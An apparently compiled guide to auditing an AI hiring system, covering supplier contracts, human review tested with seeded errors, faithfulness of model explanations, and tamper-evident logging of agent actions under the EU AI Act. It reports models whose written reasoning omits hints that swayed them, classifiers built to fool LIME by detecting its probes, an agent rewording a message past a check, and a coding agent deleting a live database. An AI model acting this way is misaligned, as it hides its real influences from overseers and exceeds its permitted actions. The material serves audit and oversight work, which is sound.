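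A supplier that cannot share its training data can at least document it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) describes inventories that record where the data came from and how it was processed, with cryptographic links to the datasets. An auditor could use these links to check that the supplier has not replaced a dataset since recording it.

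### Contracts and the EU's AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a part of it, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs from the supplier to comply with the Act.

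While lawmakers were negotiating this year's amendments, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend these duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable. The current text, reproduced in *Article 25 responsibilities along the AI value chain*, explicitly includes AI models among the supplied parts.

The employer can benefit from this article only if it is the system's provider. In the example it probably is, because it assembled the system itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that uses someone else's AI system can also become a provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, such as using a general office assistant to select job applicants. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information. An employer that buys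 a finished hiring product and uses it as intended would normally not be the provider, so the Article 25(4) agreement would be between the product's maker and the maker's suppliers.

The agreement also serves the provider's own compliance with the Act. An independent auditor who wants to check something else, such as the employer's ethics policy, may have no right to the supplier's information. The employer should therefore negotiate audit terms before it buys:

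- The auditor may test the agent through an account with the same settings as the employer's.
- The supplier discloses its own prompts and filters to the auditor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
- The supplier provides its test results for each group, with the number of test cases.
- The supplier keeps the tested version available until the audit ends.
- The supplier obtains the same rights from its own suppliers.
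- The auditor may publish its findings, including any refusal of access.

A small employer may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a large AI company, in which case the auditor can test the agent only from the outside.

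## Auditing human review and explanations

The recruiter in the hiring example decides on every application that gets past the software. An auditor can treat the recruiter as another component that receives applications and scores, produces invitations, and makes mistakes at a measurable rate.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article's text. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output.

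Reviewers can correct only the errors they see. With the relaxed eligibility rule, the hiring software rejects 1,170 of 2,000 applicants before anyone sees their applications, so a recruiter cannot correct any mistakes among those rejections. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so the auditor should ask how the employer justifies these rejections.

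Suppose that for the 830 applications that reach the recruiter, the screen recommends "invite" for scores of 0.8 or more and "do not invite" for the rest. An override is a decision that differs from this recommendation.

| What the auditor needs | What the auditor can learn from it | Example from the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the recruiter sees it | Whether the design pushes people to agree | One click accepts a recommendation, but an override requires a written reason |
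| Time spent on each case | Whether the recruiter could have read the application | Half the decisions take under 20 seconds |
| Overrides by group and direction | Whether the recruiter corrects the software or adds a bias | The recruiter turns down 5% of recommended applicants from A and 15% from B |
| Training materials and attendance | Whether recruiters know what the score measures and where it fails | The training never mentions career breaks |
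| Workload and targets | Whether careful review is feasible | Each recruiter has to clear 150 applications a day |
| Authority to overrule | Whether recruiters can disagree without trouble | A manager questions every override |
| Outcomes of overruled cases | Whether the overrides were right | How candidates invited against the recommendation did at interview |

Some evidence suggests that these details matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Who does the reviewing may matter too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so this doesn't prove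 to an employer that a course would help.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Suppose the recruiter overrides 20 of the software's 1,000 recommendations. The override rate is 2% whether the software made 20 mistakes and the recruiter caught them all, or it made 200 and the recruiter caught a tenth of them.

An accurate system can make its reviewer less attentive. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* describes an experiment in which people checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around letters in images. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall, but they more often accepted a box around the wrong letter. If an employer improves its scoring model, recruiters may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

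An auditor could ask independent experts to judge a sample of the cases in which the recruiter agreed with the software. This works well if errors are common, but if only 1% of the agreements are wrong, the experts would have to read about 1,500 applications to find 15 errors.

### Seeded errors

A more efficient test is to place known wrong recommendations among the real cases and count how many the reviewer catches.

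1. The auditor writes invented applications and has at least two qualified people agree on the right decision for each.
2. The auditor attaches wrong recommendations to some of them, imitating mistakes that the model really makes.
3. The auditor attaches correct recommendations to others, because a recruiter who overruled everything would catch every error.
4. The employer mixes both kinds into the normal workload at a low rate, without telling recruiters which cases are invented.
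5. The employer removes the invented applicants before the agent writes to them or they take a real applicant's place.

Suppose the auditor seeds 50 errors and the recruiter catches 15. The estimated catch rate is then 30%, with a margin of about 13 percentage points because the sample is small. Suppose independent experts also consider 15 of the recruiter's 20 real overrides justified. If real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, the auditor can estimate how many errors the software made in the 1,000 real cases by dividing the 15 justified overrides by the 30% catch rate.

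| | Recruiter catches 15 of 50 | Recruiter catches 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| Override rate in real cases | 2% | 2% |
| Justified overrides in real cases | 15 | 15 |
| Estimated errors in real cases | 50 | 17 |
| Estimated errors that got through | 35 | 2 |

Both recruiters have the same override rate, but the first lets most errors through, while the second is attentive and works with a fairly accurate system. These are rough estimates. For the first recruiter, the margin of error on the catch rate alone means the true number of errors could be from about 35 to 90.

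The average can also hide a difference between kinds of error. Suppose 25 of the seeded errors were weak applications marked "invite" and 25 were strong ones marked "do not invite", and the recruiter caught 12 of the first kind and 3 of the second. Review would then protect the employer from almost half of the bad invitations but help only 12% of the wrongly marked strong applicants. The auditor should also vary the applicants' group to check whether the recruiter corrects errors against strong applicants from group A more often than errors against those from group B.

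The test doesn't reveal why the recruiter missed an error. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), catching errors depends on whether they are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on pathologists' use of AI, describes isolating automation bias by counting how often wrong computer output overturns a person's correct first judgement. In the hiring example, the auditor could give the same 50 applications to comparable recruiters without the recommendations. If they judge 40 correctly, the recommendations are probably misleading people. If they judge only 16 correctly, the recruiters may need better training or more information.

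### What airports have learned from planted threats

Many airports have long used a version of this test, called threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the security officer notices it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years.

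To find out how many tests it takes to tell good officers from bad ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation between officers' scores that comes from real differences rather than chance. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. The usual recommendation is at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the officer, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 tests. An auditor may therefore be able to use 50 seeded errors to judge how well review works overall, but they are too few to justify disciplining an individual recruiter.

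The airport also had people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who did well with the projected images were more likely to find these items, which suggests that planted threats measure a real skill. But officers found projected threats more often than real ones, probably because some of the projections were easy or looked artificial. A recruiter's catch rate on seeded errors may likewise overstate how many of the model's own errors the recruiter catches, if the seeded errors are cruder.

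Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the images contained one. Students missed fewer Ts when the researchers added 50 images with known answers and feedback. Further experiments suggested that the extra images helped mainly by making targets seem more common, and only with targets similar to the planted ones. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading job applications, but an auditor should still allow for recruiters becoming more careful during the audit. An employer could also plant errors permanently to keep recruiters more careful.

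A single test may not stay valid for long. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's (2018) study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

Langer and colleagues contrast experiments of this kind with checklists, on which an auditor might tick off that the overseer has had training and that there is a stop button. Checklists take little effort, but an auditor who relies on them may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments give real evidence of whether oversight works, but they need expertise and their results may not apply to other settings. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. For review of individual cases, seeding errors seems easy enough to do from the start, since recruiters only have to do their normal work.

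### What happens when people review biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates: two White men, two equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one candidate who lacked the qualifications. Participants therefore had to favour one group slightly, and the researchers recorded which.

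For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice favoured the White candidates 49% of the time. With simulated AI advice, participants chose them 75% of the time when the advice favoured them in 74% of cases, 90% when it always favoured them, and 9% when it always favoured the other candidates. Even participants who considered the advice poor often shifted their choices towards it.

The candidates in this experiment were equally qualified, so following the advice never meant choosing a worse one. The experiment therefore measures how people break ties. It doesn't show that they would accept an obviously weak candidate. Most participants were also not experienced recruiters.

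Researchers at the European Commission and the Polytechnic University of Valencia had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or loan (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each grade.

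The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, but the advice still affected the outcome. Without AI advice, they tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, and the discriminatory one reversed it. Their own preferences also influenced their choices with or without AI advice, so some of their overrides replaced the model's bias with their own. An auditor therefore can't count overrides as successes without checking who benefited.

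Evidence from real recruitment is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In searches where recruiters looked at the AI's recommendations, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's was 0.71 for the top recommendations and 0.79 for the recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted. Human review thus moved the ratio a little over a quarter of the way to 1.

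After adding candidates they had found themselves, these recruiters reached 0.85, compared with 0.81 for recruiters who had ignored the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start. Jobindex also hides candidates' names, photos and gender, and review might help less where recruiters can see them.

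Together, these studies suggest that human review can reduce a model's bias, pass it on or add to it. The auditor can find out which by calculating the impact ratio for the same applications from both the software's recommendations and the recruiter's decisions.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Applicants can catch errors too, if they know that software assessed them, why it rejected them and how to object. Verma and colleagues quote European ethics guidelines that call for "adequate and accessible redress" and say that people need to know when they are dealing with an AI system.

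An auditor can test this by following real cases or by using mystery shoppers, testers who pose as applicants.

| | Real cases | Mystery-shopper cases |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Check what the employer told 50 rejected applicants about the software, and when | Apply through the public website and record where the notice appears |
| Reasons | Compare the reason in each rejection letter with the step at which the application failed | Submit a strong application with a career break and check whether the letter mentions the break |
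| Appeal | Follow each appeal from submission to decision, and compare results by group | Appeal against some rejections that are mistaken and some that are correct |

Real cases show what happened to people with something at stake, and the auditor can ask those people whether they understood the letter. But few applicants may have appealed, and a low number of appeals is as ambiguous as a low override rate, because applicants may have accepted the decisions or may not have found the appeal form.

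An auditor who uses mystery shoppers knows the right answer in advance. Suppose the software misreads an unusual date format as a career break. The auditor submits 20 applications with this format and 20 with real career breaks, then appeals all 40 rejections. If the employer reverses 18 of the mistaken rejections and 1 of the correct ones, the appeals process works. If it reverses 4 of the mistaken rejections and 3 of the correct ones, the process hardly distinguishes between them. The auditor should also find out who decides the appeals, since a recruiter who sees the same score and has no authority to overrule it will probably repeat the first decision.

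The employer has to agree to these tests because they take up its staff's time. The tests also can't go much further than the first interview, because an invented applicant would have to turn up for it.

### Whether explanations count as evidence

A rejection letter can give the wrong reasons even if nobody intends to deceive. If a fixed rule made the decision, the auditor can check the stated reason against the code. This is much harder for a trained model, whose explanations usually come from a separate tool that estimates which details affected the decision.

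Such tools can be fooled. LIME, which produced the explanations in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, makes many altered copies of an input and observes how the model's output changes. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated against real people but not when they detected these altered copies, so LIME's explanations showed harmless reasons. An employer could use the same trick to make a model that penalises group B appear to rely only on experience.

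In 2020, Le Merrer and Trédan compared a company that explains its decisions remotely with a bouncer who turns people away for one reason and gives another. Someone who receives a single explanation can't detect the lie, but an auditor with many cases has a better chance. If rejection letters to group B cite a lack of experience, but applicants from group A with the same experience passed, the stated reason cannot be the whole explanation.

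Language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that someone favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models hints on 498 multiple-choice questions and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged them. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword analysis found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers shown to users. An auditor who sees only the final answer may therefore miss most of the influences that the reasoning would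 reveal.

The exact percentages depend on the method, and newer models may behave differently. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie, but it doesn't help an auditor much when the reasoning omits the influence of an applicant's parental leave.

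The auditor can run the same kind of test on the hiring system's agent. Suppose adding "returning from parental leave" to a profile changes the interview times the agent offers in 40 of 200 cases, but the agent's stated reasons mention the leave in only 10 of those 40. An auditor who relied on the stated reasons would find only a quarter of the affected cases.

An explanation is therefore a claim for the auditor to test. It can't establish that the system met a criterion, but it can show the auditor what to test next. If an explanation attributes a lower score to a career break, the auditor can vary the break in the next test. An explanation that mentions a protected trait is a strong reason to investigate, and one that contradicts the records is a finding in itself. Explanations can also help applicants correct mistakes. An applicant who learns that the software counted a career break in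 2024 can send proof of employment for that year.

Explanations may also improve review. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports this benefit in its title, but in the experiment with HR and banking professionals, explanations did not stop participants from following discriminatory advice. An employer who claims that explanations help its recruiters can test this by seeding 50 errors with explanations and 50 without. If recruiters catch 15 of the errors without explanations, they would need to catch about 25 of those with explanations for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

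## Auditing logs and the actions of AI agents

An auditor can test a stated reason against the records only if the records contain the relevant facts and nobody has altered them. In the hiring system, most of those records are in the event log. The log matters most for the bought-in agent, because the agent's messages and bookings take effect outside the system, and an auditor cannot find out what it did last March by running it again.

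### Debugging logs and audit trails

Developers mostly keep logs to find out why software failed. As Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, each part of a program writes log entries at its programmer's discretion, often as free text, and nobody guarantees that they are complete or unaltered. An entry like "14:02 mail tool OK, 310 ms" is enough for a developer checking whether the mail tool works. An auditor also needs to know who received the message, what it said, who asked for it, which rule applied and whether anyone approved it. An audit trail records these facts in the same fields every time and protects them against later changes.

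Fixed fields also make a record easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a recorder for AI agents on invented incidents. In one incident, they searched for the safety check on a harmful command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured record returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote the incidents and queries themselves and compared their recorder with a very plain log, so a mature commercial product might return fewer irrelevant matches than that log did.

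Agents require more of a log because they call tools, which are other programs that send messages, change databases or make payments. One task can involve thousands of calls, and the harm may come from their order. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database. To explain such an incident, an investigator must establish which command ran, which safety check evaluated it and whether a person approved it.

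Researchers disagree about whether to log an agent's reasoning as well. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) advise developers to record it, including the plans an agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. Written reasoning often omits what influenced a model, so auditors should give more weight to the action the agent proposed and the exact command that ran, though a rejected plan could still be a useful lead.

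### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what a record must contain for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict about an agent's action. They write the verdict as five items:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is whether it complied with a stated policy, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is how the record is protected against alteration. For example, if the hiring agent sent a rejection to applicant 417, the full verdict might be that it sent the message at 14:02, on its second attempt after a check had blocked the first; that this violated the rule on prior approval; that a named recruiter had instructed the agent to send it; and that the log recording this is digitally signed.

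Each item requires a different property of the record, and these properties are the five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Main metrics | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: average share of the necessary details preserved for them | 950 of 1,000 messages appear (0.95), each with 3 of 5 necessary details (0.6) |
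| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: share of phases in the record. Gap burden: total length of the missing phases | The log shows drafting and sending but not the blocked attempt and the redrafting between them (0.5); the missing phases took 7 steps |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: share of rules an auditor can decide from the record. Audit detection latency: time from a violation until the record reveals it | 6 of 8 rules (0.75) |
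| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with a full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth: average number of links recovered | 700 of 1,000 messages (0.7) |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity strength: a scale from 0 to 3. Verification cost: time needed to check the whole record | Level 0, because an administrator can edit any entry |

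Coverage and fidelity measure different faults. A log could list every message the agent sent, for a coverage rate of 1, but omit all the recipients and texts. Missing phases matter because, without a record of the blocked attempt, an auditor could not distinguish an ordinary rejection from one that the agent had reworded to get past a check. A phase may also be missing from the log because it never happened. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem unsolved.

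To calculate the coverage rate, the auditor needs a second source besides the log, such as the mail provider's list of sent messages, because the total includes actions that the log missed. A high coverage rate can also hide a pattern in the missing actions. A rate of 0.95 would be alarming if all 50 missing messages were rejections of people from group B.

Nian and colleagues call an agent's run auditable if its main metrics all reach thresholds chosen for that system. They don't say how to choose the thresholds, so an employer could set them low enough to pass. The employer should therefore fix them in advance, as with fairness criteria.

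### When a missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the employer has a rule that the agent may send a rejection only after a recruiter has approved it. This is a structural policy, meaning that a program could check it against recorded facts. The log entry for applicant 417 looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Send message |
| Recipient | Applicant 417 |
| Text | Rejection, standard wording |
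| Time sent | 14:02 |
| Approved by | The log has no such field |
| Time of approval | The log has no such field |

Nian and colleagues prove that nobody can decide from this log whether the rule was followed. Checking a policy requires certain fields, and the relevant entries must together contain all of them. If any of these fields is missing from every relevant entry, the result is ⊥ ("undecidable") instead of "comply" or "violate".

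Logging more events in this format would not help, since 10,000 rejections would only give the auditor 10,000 undecidable cases. The auditor must not report compliance just because the log shows no violation, or a violation just because it shows no approval. If the log had an approval field that the software filled in whenever a recruiter approved a message, an empty field would be evidence that nobody had approved it.

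The auditor might find the approvals elsewhere, such as in the recruiters' emails, and add them to the record. But someone would have to match the emails to the rejections, and a recruiter could have written an approval after the rejection was sent. Adding an approval field to the log would be more reliable, though it would help only with messages sent after the change.

The approval field should contain more than "yes". Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend recording who approved the action, when, and what the approver saw on the screen, ideally with a digital signature tied to that action. An auditor could then check that the approval came before the message was sent and covered the same text, but still would not know whether the recruiter had read it. Tallam warns that people who get too many requests with too little context start to rubber-stamp them. Seeded errors would reveal this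 here too.

The proposition applies only to structural policies. For a rule such as "rejections must be respectful", the log can supply the messages, but people have to judge whether they are respectful.

### Responsibility when agents delegate

Suppose a recruiter tells the hiring agent to inform the unsuccessful candidates. The agent passes one message to another company's translation agent, which sends it through a mail tool. If the log records only that the translation agent used the mail tool, the auditor knows which agent sent the message but not on whose behalf.

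Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this the attribution gap. They consider such an action more dangerous than one without a valid login, because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the company Strata in which only 28% of organisations said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Survey answers are weak evidence of what organisations can trace, but technical work points to the same weakness. The recorder that Nian and colleagues tested captured which component carried out an action but only part of the chain behind it.

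One remedy is to log every delegated action with a reference to the request that caused it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log entry records which agent made the request, how much authority it passed on, and the hash of the corresponding entry in that agent's log. An auditor can follow these references from the message back to the recruiter if both companies open their logs. According to Bengio and colleagues, whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping the trail coherent. In this example that would probably be the employer, which should therefore require its suppliers by contract to pass the references on.

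Digital signatures can make the chain harder to deny, but Surapani and colleagues point out that they prove only that the holder of a key authorised something. For example, if the recruiter signs the instruction "inform the unsuccessful candidates" and the agent wrongly counts applicant 417 among them, the signature is genuine, but the recruiter never decided to reject this person. Asking the recruiter to approve each message would tie the signatures more closely to the recruiter's decisions, but it would take more of the recruiter's time.

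### Hash chains and the four levels of integrity

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry includes the previous entry's hash, and the software computes the entry's own hash from all its contents, including that earlier hash. The table uses invented three-character hashes, but real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00 Agent drafts rejection of applicant 417 | 000 | 7c1 |
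| 2 | 14:01 Recruiter refuses approval | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | 14:02 Agent sends rejection | e40 | 2b9 |

Suppose an administrator later changes "refuses" to "grants" in entry 2. The entry's hash is now 5d8, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, e40, so the two no longer match. The administrator could recalculate entry 3 as well, but this would change the last hash from 2b9 to, say, f13. The log would then be consistent, and an auditor would notice the change only if they had received 2b9 on the day.

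Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a record on four levels:

- **Level 0, none:** people can change entries without detection.
- **Level 1, append-only:** nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes tie them together.
- **Level 2, hash-chained:** changing an entry breaks the links after it.
- **Level 3, signed:** entries or batches also carry digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the original system.

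An employer that holds the signing key could rewrite the log and sign it again, so Level 3 is not enough if the auditor suspects the employer. Someone outside the company has to hold a recent hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish theirs on a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They think this is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone they both trust. An employer could instead send the latest hash to its auditor every evening.

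The employer also has to start signing its logs in time because, as Nian and colleagues note, signing an old log protects it only from then on and does not prove that it was unaltered before.

### What a chain cannot show

If someone deletes entry 3 in the example, entries 1 and 2 still fit together, so the chain alone doesn't reveal the deletion. Tallam deleted one random entry in each of 2,000 trials, and the chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. Regularly certifying the latest hash raised detection to 100%. The test logs must have been short, because a random deletion hits the last of n entries only 1/n of the time. The chain would miss very few random deletions in a long log, but someone hiding the agent's latest action would delete the last entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000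 events, and the chain alone missed them only at the last position.

An employer could also keep two internally consistent versions of the log and show one to the auditor and the other to a regulator. Checking each version against a hash the employer deposited earlier would expose the false one.

No form of chaining reveals events that were never logged. If the agent can send mail by a route that bypasses the recorder, the chain stays intact even though the message is missing. Entries can also be false from the start, for example if an attacker controls the computer that writes them. An entry that names a model does not prove that this was the model the employer had approved.

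The auditor can look for missing events by checking a sample of entries from the mail provider's list against the log, and a sample from the log against the list, as with the training data. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest running the gateway for all tool calls on protected hardware that can prove which software it runs. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built such a system.

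### Evidence on gaps, cost and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three studies, which examine whether current agents fall short, whether keeping good records slows agents down, and what an auditor can do when logs are missing.

In the first study, a program scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects for security flaws. It reported 617 and rated 269 (44%) of them as critical. About 64% involved tools that accept whatever the language model sends them without checking. The researchers argue that a system with such flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the scan did not measure what the projects log. The number of real flaws may also be much lower than 617. Only 134 findings were in the highest confidence category, and when a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, a popular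 AI assistant, it classified 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

The second study tested Aegis, software that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Aegis allows the call, blocks it or asks a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were under about 23 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible unless the call has to wait for a person. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of only 48 microseconds per event for their recorder, which does not screen calls. Speed is therefore a weak reason for an employer not to log its agent's actions properly.

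The third study covered the case where only an agent team's final text survives. The researchers had agents embed a hidden statistical signal in their choice of words, which an auditor with the right key can use to estimate which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a test with all agent identifiers removed, it identified the right agent only 21.5% to 24.5% of the time, which is better than the 0% to 4.2% for other methods but far too unreliable for blaming anyone. The method also requires the employer to set up the signal in advance, and it cannot establish whether a recruiter approved a message.

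The same research group built all three tools and has not yet audited a single system on all five dimensions. The delay measurements are the most convincing results because they are simple and two groups found small delays using different software.

### The five-plane architecture

Nian and colleagues describe what to measure, while Tallam describes how to build a system that produces the evidence. A "reasoning plane" evaluates each action an agent proposes. Four other planes, for the network, identity, devices and data, carry out the decision using the company's existing security software. The reasoning plane creates one record per decision, and the other planes add whether they carried out their part of it, so an auditor doesn't have to piece the decision together from five separate logs.

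The contents of this record closely match the five items in Nian and colleagues' verdict.

| Item in the verdict | Part of Tallam's record |
|---|---|
| Action | The decision, and each plane's report on carrying it out |
| Context | Identifiers that link the record to others from the same task |
| Compliance | The policy clauses behind the decision |
| Responsibility | The whole chain of people and agents, with the permissions each passed on |
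| Integrity | A signature on each record and a chain across records |

Tallam also says that when an auditor has only part of the evidence, the available records should set a limit on what the agent could have done, and further records should only narrow that limit. Suppose the translation agent's owner refuses to open its logs, but the employer's records show that the agent had permission only to send messages. The auditor cannot tell what the agent sent, but can rule out that it cancelled interviews, provided the software enforced the permission.

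In 1,000 simulated tasks, such reconstructions never excluded an action that had taken place. However, Tallam simulated both the agent and the four enforcement planes, so the result confirms that the logic works but doesn't show that a company could deploy it. The design also depends on agent software that lets the reasoning plane intervene. Most current software allows this when the agent calls a tool, but little of it does when the agent forms its plan.

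### The logging duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*) requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. This requirement and the Act's other high-risk rules will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Surapani and colleagues note that some systems in fields such as employment are exempt from the high-risk rules, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but that systems that profile people are never exempt. The hiring system is very unlikely to qualify for the exemption because it scores applicants.

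Article 12 requires the logs to cover events relevant to detecting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. It prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results. It has no such list for hiring systems, so an employer could argue that a log without an approval field complies. It also doesn't mention hash chains or signatures.

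*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and poor oversight. The missing approval field is a good example. It is uncertain whether a court would read Article 12 this way.

Technical standards may make the logging duty more specific. According to the German engineering association VDE, the draft European standard EN 18229-1 covers how to choose which events to log and which ones the system's users need for monitoring. It refers to a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Neither standard was final in June (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

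Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to *Record-Keeping*, a draft guide to the Act by the company BAUER GROUP. That minimum is too short for the criterion in the hiring example, which covers a full calendar year. An employer that deleted logs after six months would lose January's entries before the year ended, and the auditor could not reach a verdict.

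### Full records and privacy

Keeping everything for longer creates privacy and security problems. The hiring log contains names, career histories and rejections, and EU data protection law requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold. Bengio and colleagues also cite Google's warning that attackers can target logs.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the sensitive contents out of the chain, which holds only hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool. The system encrypts the full contents of each event with a different key and stores them separately. An auditor investigating three of 1,000 messages receives three keys, decrypts those messages and checks them against the hashes. But the system derives these keys from a shared key for each batch of events, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read the whole batch.

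Hashes can also reveal short contents. If a field can only contain "pass" or "reject", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

Separate storage also helps when an applicant asks the employer to delete their data. Removing an entry would break the chain, but the employer could instead destroy the entry's key, which would make the message unreadable and leave its hash in place. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the employer would also have to destroy or replace the batch key, because it could be used to regenerate the deleted key. The researchers do not claim that this satisfies data protection law. When a company routinely deletes old entries, Tallam suggests keeping enough hashes to verify the rest of the chain.

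Another approach is to record less. Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records of risky actions and summaries of the rest, and limiting who may read the logs and for what purpose. But if an employer summarises or blacks out the wrong field, an auditor can't tell whether a rule was followed. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

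The employer can reduce this risk by first listing its rules and then working out which log fields are needed to check each one. To check the rule on prior approval, an auditor needs an applicant number, hashes of the approved and sent texts, the approver's identity, and the times of approval and sending. The log can leave out the applicant's name and career history.

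## Designing the interface an auditor works through

An audit interface is software that lets the auditor read log entries and run tests without going through the employer's engineers. Good records are of little use if the auditor has to ask the engineers for every log entry and every test, because the engineers would learn what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor could not be sure that they ran the tests as requested.

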